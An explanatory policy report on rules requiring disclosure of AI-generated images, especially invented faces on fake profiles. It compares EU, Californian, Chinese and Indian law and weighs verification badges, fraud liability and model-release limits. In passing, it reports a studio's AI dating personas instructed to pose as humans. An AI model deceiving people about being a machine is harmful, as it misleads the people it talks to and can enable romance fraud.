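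More detailed disclosure can also reduce trust in people who use AI honestly. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite a study of news disclosures in which detailed notices led readers to check sources more often but lowered their trust and their interest in subscribing. Participants still said they preferred the detailed notices.

### The cost to honest users

People may be trusted less for disclosing that they used AI. LeeYouk and Karahalios describe 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. In LeeYouk and Karahalios's own preliminary interviews, one creator had not disclosed small AI edits to magazine pictures, partly because they feared viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past.

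An explanation may reduce the penalty. In a study by Li and Lu, also cited by LeeYouk and Karahalios, people responded better to generated news images when the publisher said it had used them to protect someone's privacy rather than to save money. They still trusted the organisation less than if it had used photographs. Someone who uses an invented face for safety could give the same privacy explanation, but a fraudster could give it too.

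The trade-off becomes worse if deceptive users avoid labels. If the fraudsters in the earlier example removed the marks from 19 of their 20 AI-generated faces, the platform would label 99 honest accounts and one deceptive one. A labelled account would be no more likely than any other to be deceptive, yet viewers might still trust it less, and the 19 unlabelled fakes might gain a little credibility.

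Researchers have measured only part of this trade-off for faces. Liefooghe and colleagues measured the loss of trust with photographs of real people, and Long and colleagues used photographs and AI portraits of real people, so neither result comes from labels on wholly invented faces. Mitrevska and colleagues labelled invented faces but measured attention and brain activity instead of trust.

The evidence on wording and unlabelled fakes comes from news and political posts. Wittenberg and colleagues asked what people thought of the post, not the person who posted it, and Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred the profile pictures so they would not influence the answers. To measure the whole trade-off, researchers could put labelled AI-generated faces, unlabelled ones and ordinary photographs on otherwise identical profiles in one feed, and count how many contact requests people accept from each.

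## How disclosure rules are designed and what they can reach

The European Union, California, China and India all have rules in force that require someone to disclose AI-generated images. Legislators adopted these rules without waiting for experiments on profile pictures. The rules differ in who must act, which largely determines what they can do about an invented face on a false profile.

### The parts of a disclosure rule

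A disclosure rule can apply to the company behind an image generator, the person who uses the picture, or the platform that displays it. The company can mark every picture when generating it, but does not know how people will use it. The user knows the purpose, but a dishonest user will ignore the rule. The platform can show a label to everyone who sees the picture, but first has to find out that AI made it.

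Each rule must also define which images require disclosure. A broad definition, such as any image made with AI, is easy to apply but also covers cartoons and greeting cards. A narrow one, such as an image that resembles a real person, may miss invented faces altogether. The disclosure can be a hidden mark for software, a visible label for people, or both. Most rules exempt minor editing, and some also exempt private use or set lighter requirements for art. Finally, an authority must be able to find and punish offenders, which is much easier with a company that sells a generator that doesn't mark its images than with an anonymous fraudster abroad.

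### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider, which develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, must put machine-readable marks on synthetic images and give people a way to detect them. A deployer, which uses a system for professional purposes, must visibly label what the Act calls "deep fakes" and cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable marks to do so.

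Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but under an amending law, providers of generators already on the market by that date had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Pictures generated before 2 August need neither a mark nor a label, so a fraudster who uses them breaks neither rule.

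The provider's duty clearly covers invented faces, because it applies to synthetic images in general. It is less clear whether the deployer's duty covers them. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Read literally, this definition covers a deepfake of a real person but not an image of an invented one.

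The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) adopt a wider reading. Under them, a deepfake need only resemble someone who "exists, can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", and realistic AI-generated personas count as persons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig had already concluded from the draft guidelines, in *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, that a natural-looking fictitious person is a deepfake even if no real person's rights are involved.

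The Commission bases its reading on the purpose of the rule, which is to reduce deception and fraud. An invented stranger can deceive people as well as a copied celebrity can. The main argument against this reading is that the word "existing" hardly limits the definition if any plausible person qualifies. The Commission itself also asks deployers to judge resemblance by comparing the picture with the subject it simulates, and an invented face has no such subject. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

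A deployer must label a deep fake even when not trying to deceive anyone. The test is whether the foreseeable audience, including any children or elderly people likely to see it, would take it for genuine. An invented face on a company's staff page would therefore need a label, while the same face in a fantasy game probably would not. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works must still disclose their use of deep fakes, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

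People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duty to label. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* reports that the draft guidelines did not extend this exemption to publicly available deep fakes that could affect matters of public interest. The examples in the final version do not include that condition, and they cover deep fakes that individuals spread on social media in a personal capacity. However, regular income or freelance work makes the use professional. For example, a woman who uses an AI-generated portrait to hide from a violent former partner does not have to label it on her private account, but she does have to label it on the page where she sells her translations.

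The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives companies a recognised way to comply. Under the code, providers should combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, since neither is reliable enough alone. They must also offer a free detection tool and delete uploaded pictures immediately after checking them. Deployers use an icon with the letters "AI", or an equivalent label, that viewers can see without clicking. The code describes the label as information about a picture's origin, not its trustworthiness, a distinction that participants in labelling experiments often missed.

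The European Commission lists 95 signatories for the providers' part of the code and 192 for the deployers' part. The providers include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models. Adobe, Midjourney and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, are not on the list. The Commission says companies outside the code must still obey the Act and have to show regulators that their own measures are adequate.

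National authorities enforce most of these duties, and the EU's AI Office supervises companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for smaller firms the lower of the two limits applies. Anyone affected can complain to the authorities.

### California

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the makers of image generators to put a hidden disclosure in every image their systems create. Where feasible, the disclosure gives the names of the company and the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The requirement applies even if the image doesn't resemble anyone or pass as authentic, so it clearly covers invented faces, whereas it is uncertain whether the EU's rules do.

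The Act originally applied only to systems with more than 1,000,000 monthly users. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026, removed this threshold with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act now covers anyone who produces a generator publicly accessible in California. SB 1000 also revised the rules on detection tools and licences. The California Senate's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes a plan to stop requiring companies to offer users an optional visible label. Without that option, viewers would depend on platforms to make hidden marks visible.

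Platforms have no such duty until 1 January 2027, when a 2025 amendment, AB 853, will require large social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines to look for provenance data that follows a recognised standard. They must tell users when the data reliably indicates that AI made or substantially altered the content, and must not knowingly remove the data. This addresses one of the main failures in the platform audits, in which most marks disappeared after upload. But the duty may not extend to companies' own watermarks, such as SynthID, which survive uploads best, unless a standards body has adopted their specifications.

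From the same date, websites that offer generators for download must not knowingly provide one that omits the required disclosures. Starting in 2028, camera and phone makers must set new devices to embed a record of origin by default.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) lists scams among the harms of synthetic content. The Act's duties fall on the companies that make, license, host or distribute the technology and its output, and it does not require scammers to label anything. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company in breach for a whole year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation per day, far below the EU's maximum.

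### China and India

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that provide generation services must add hidden marks to a file's metadata, and must add visible labels when a service could confuse the public. Earlier Chinese regulations name face generation as one such service, separately from face swapping, so the visible-label requirement clearly covers invented faces.

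Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and platforms must check for the hidden marks. If a platform finds no mark and no declaration but detects signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI. A user can ask a generation service for a picture without a visible label. The service must then tell the user that they are responsible for labelling it, and must keep a log for at least six months. The log could help investigators trace a fraudster, even though the victim sees no label on the picture.

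India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover images, audio and video that seem real and show a person or event that people would probably take for a natural person or an actual event. An invented face seems to qualify, because it only has to pass for a natural person, not a particular one. The rules could be read as covering only identifiable individuals, but that reading would exempt many of the pictures most likely to pass as genuine.

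Online services that let people create such content must label it and embed a permanent record where technically feasible. Social media services with more than 5 million registered users in India must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, use technical measures to check the answers, and show a label. A service that knowingly tolerates violations can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

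| Rule | Trigger | Does it cover an invented face? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, hidden mark | AI-generated images in general | Yes | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older systems |
| EU, visible label | Realistic content that would falsely appear authentic | Yes, on the Commission's reading | 2 August 2026 |
| California, hidden mark | AI-generated images from publicly accessible systems | Yes | 2 August 2026; 30 September for smaller providers |
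| California, platform duties | Standard provenance data in a file | Only if the file has such data | 1 January 2027 |
| China | Content from AI generation services | Yes | 1 September 2025 |
| India | Content that passes for a real person or event | Probably | 20 February 2026 |

### A scammer with an open-weight model

Suppose a scammer downloads an open-weight image model, one whose developer has published the trained network for anyone to run. The scammer uses it on a home computer to generate a portrait of a pleasant woman of about fifty, then posts the portrait on a dating site and starts asking people for money.

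In the EU, the developer of an open-source model may have no duty to mark the images it generates, because Article 50 applies to complete AI systems and the Commission treats a bare open-source model as a component. Developers are only encouraged to build marks into the model. Someone who publishes a complete open-source program that generates images counts as a provider and must include marking. But a user who can edit the program can delete the step that adds the marks, and the publisher has no control over that copy.

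California's rule for download sites comes closer to addressing this problem. From January, a site may not offer a generator that it knows adds no disclosures. This should make generators that don't mark their output harder to find, though it won't remove existing copies or stop sites abroad that ignore the law. Sites could also still offer a program that adds marks by default, and a scammer could remove the marking step after downloading it. California requires companies to end the licence of a customer who disables the marks, but they can do little about an anonymous downloader.

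If the Commission's reading of "deep fake" is right, EU law clearly requires the scammer to label the picture as AI-generated. The personal exemption does not apply, because regular income from fraud makes the activity professional. The duty also covers scammers living outside the EU if they intend people there to see the picture. But it does not protect the victim, because someone prepared to commit fraud will not add a label that might ruin it. At most, the missing label gives prosecutors another offence to charge if they catch the scammer.

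Under the AI Act, displaying the portrait does not by itself make the dating site a deployer. The Commission encourages sites to preserve marks and help users detect AI content, but this picture has no mark to preserve. The California duties that start in January would not help either, even if the dating site counted as a large social network, because the picture has no mark.

Only China and India require platforms to look for AI-generated content that carries no marks. If their rules applied to this dating site, it would have to run a detector on the portrait. The scammer would answer "no" to any question about AI, so the result would depend on the detector. Scanning every portrait would also flag many real people. A "suspected" label would harm them less than a suspension, but they could still get fewer replies.

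Article 50 also requires providers of chatbots to ensure that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and the Commission expects AI agents to disclose whom they act for. The studio that instructed its 4,700 AI dating personas to pose as humans would now break the chatbot rule if it served people in the EU. Telling the victim that a machine is writing would damage a romance scam far more than a small icon on the portrait, but a scammer who runs an open-weight language model can leave out that notice too.

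Disclosure has a better chance when the scammer uses a commercial generator and takes no precautions. Three things must then go right:

share of AI faces with a visible label = share made with marking tools × share of marks that survive × share of surviving marks that the platform displays

If the shares were 70%, 80% and 60%, about a third of AI-generated faces would have a label. The laws mainly raise the first and last shares. Scammers can lower the first two by changing tools or removing marks, and have more reason to do so as labels become more common. Some will not bother, just as some spam operators did not make a new face for each account.

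### Early signs of compliance

Most of the rules are too new for penalties to provide much evidence, so independent tests are the best early source. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS found no detection tool for seven companies. Those companies were not necessarily breaking the law, because the EU had given systems already on the market until December to comply, and California's Act still applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users.

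Two of the ten generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested in September may not meet the EU's rules. If the companies have changed nothing since the December deadline, the maker of the one with only a visible watermark is probably breaching the Act, which requires a machine-readable mark. The maker of the one with only unsigned metadata would have to defend using a weaker method than the code recommends. Repeating the test now would show what effect the deadline had.

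Those tests cover well-known products. Compliance among small developers and open-source projects will be harder to check, particularly in California, where SB 1000 has just brought many of them under the law.

### Objections to disclosure rules

When Meta signed the EU code, it warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). Google raised a similar concern about regulatory complexity. The concern about too many labels has some merit because the EU's legal definition of "deep fake" is much wider than the everyday meaning, as Reed Smith's *Always read the label* points out. Under the Commission's guidelines, even an AI picture that makes a product look better than it is can need a label. If most advertisements have the same icon as a false profile, people may stop noticing it. A common icon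 at least spares viewers from learning a different one on every site, and the Commission exempts minor changes such as colour correction.

Watermarks and detection tools cost money to build and run, which is a greater problem for small developers than for Google or Meta. California no longer exempts small providers. In the EU, companies can use another firm's marking technology. The code also lets providers with fewer than 1,000,000 monthly users charge for unusually heavy use of their detection tools, as long as access remains free for regulators, journalists and researchers. These provisions keep costs down, but they may leave small developers dependent on a few large companies.

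Both the EU code and California's original Act protect the privacy of people who check a picture. The Act also bars a company's detection tool from revealing information that could identify a picture's creator. AB 853, however, does not count information inside a digital signature as personal provenance data, although it defines a signature as something that identifies the user or entity behind it. Large platforms must not knowingly remove signatures that follow a recognised standard, so the rule could expose people like the filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario. Signing in the software company's name would avoid this while still showing that AI made or altered the picture.

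People also use invented faces to protect their anonymity. A hidden mark that records only which generator made the image does them little harm. A visible label may make others trust them less, and the EU's exemption for personal use does not cover people who work under a pseudonym. They could use a drawing or a landscape instead, which needs no disclosure if nobody would mistake it for a photograph of them. That is a reasonable option for many people, but a translator or consultant may lose customers by not showing a face.

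In the United States, compulsory labels also raise free speech questions because the government is requiring people to add a message to their own. Pillsbury's *New California AI Laws* describes challenges to California's rules on AI-generated content on grounds of free speech, platform liability and the limits of state enforcement powers. Hidden marks are easier to defend than visible labels because they state a fact about a file and leave the picture unchanged. California's focus on hidden marks avoids part of the constitutional problem, but it does less for viewers because it leaves the warning to platforms.

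### Verifying people instead of labelling pictures

A platform can mark the accounts it has checked instead of trying to identify every fake. To get a badge, a user might submit a live video that matches the profile picture and an identity document. The check works the same way whether a fake profile's picture was stolen or made with an open-weight model or a commercial generator, and a scammer cannot avoid it by removing a watermark.

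A badge's value depends on how many honest people take part. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accounts are deceptive and 10 of those get a badge.

| Honest users with a badge | Chance that an account with a badge is deceptive | Chance that an account without one is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.3% |

When few honest users have badges, an account without one is barely more likely to be deceptive than the 1% average for all accounts. When 80% of honest users have badges, a missing one is a reason for caution, although more than 95% of people without a badge are still honest. Wider use also puts more pressure on people who cannot or do not want to prove their identity, who may have no valid document or may be hiding from someone. The platform can reduce the risk to users by deleting documents after the check and showing others only the badge, not the user's legal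 name. A badge does not show that the person is honest, and a scammer can pay someone else to pass the check.

### Duties against false accounts and fraud

Lawmakers can also regulate the deception instead of the picture. They could require platforms to investigate accounts that share phone numbers, send the same messages to hundreds of people, or prompt repeated complaints. This would cover stolen photographs as well as invented faces. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce certain risks, though many dating sites are too small for those duties. The main danger is that a platform facing heavy fines will remove honest accounts to be safe. Requiring it to give reasons and hear appeals would limit this, at some cost. The duty to investigate would also be much less effective once a scammer moves the conversation to a private messaging service.

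Liability gives companies a financial reason to act without prescribing how. In Britain, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised payment fraud since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's firm and the firm that received the money normally share the cost equally, so both have an incentive to stop suspicious transfers. The rule applies whether the fraudster used a face, a voice or a text message.

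The British scheme covers only certain domestic transfers, so it would not help someone who moved money into their own cryptocurrency account and sent it to a scammer from there. Critics worry that customers will be less careful if they expect a refund, and that banks will delay honest payments or close accounts they consider risky. Refusing refunds to grossly negligent customers partly addresses the first concern. To assess the second, regulators would need to count delayed and refused payments as well as prevented fraud.

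Under the scheme, dating sites and social networks pay none of the refund, although many scams start there. Making them share it would give them a reason to act before the victim becomes attached to the scammer. Their share would be difficult to decide, because a victim may have used several services and a platform may have had no warning about the account. One solution is to charge a platform only if it ignored a credible report. This is fairer than automatic liability, but it does nothing for the first victim of a new profile.

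### Limits on releasing models

The most drastic alternative is to stop developers from publishing powerful image models, or to allow publication only if the marks are hard to remove. Either rule would directly target the tool in the scammer's case. A watermark built into the model would remain even if someone deleted a separate marking program, though a skilled user might still remove it by retraining the model or altering the finished picture.

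A ban would probably come too late for invented faces. StyleGAN2, whose faces are already convincing enough for a false profile, has been freely available for years, and so have capable diffusion models. A romance scammer who lost access to the newest model could use an old one or go back to stealing photographs. New restrictions would also take useful tools from researchers, artists and small companies, including detector developers who need fresh fakes for training. The case for controlling releases is stronger for other uses, such as sexual images of real people, where a better model can directly increase the harm.
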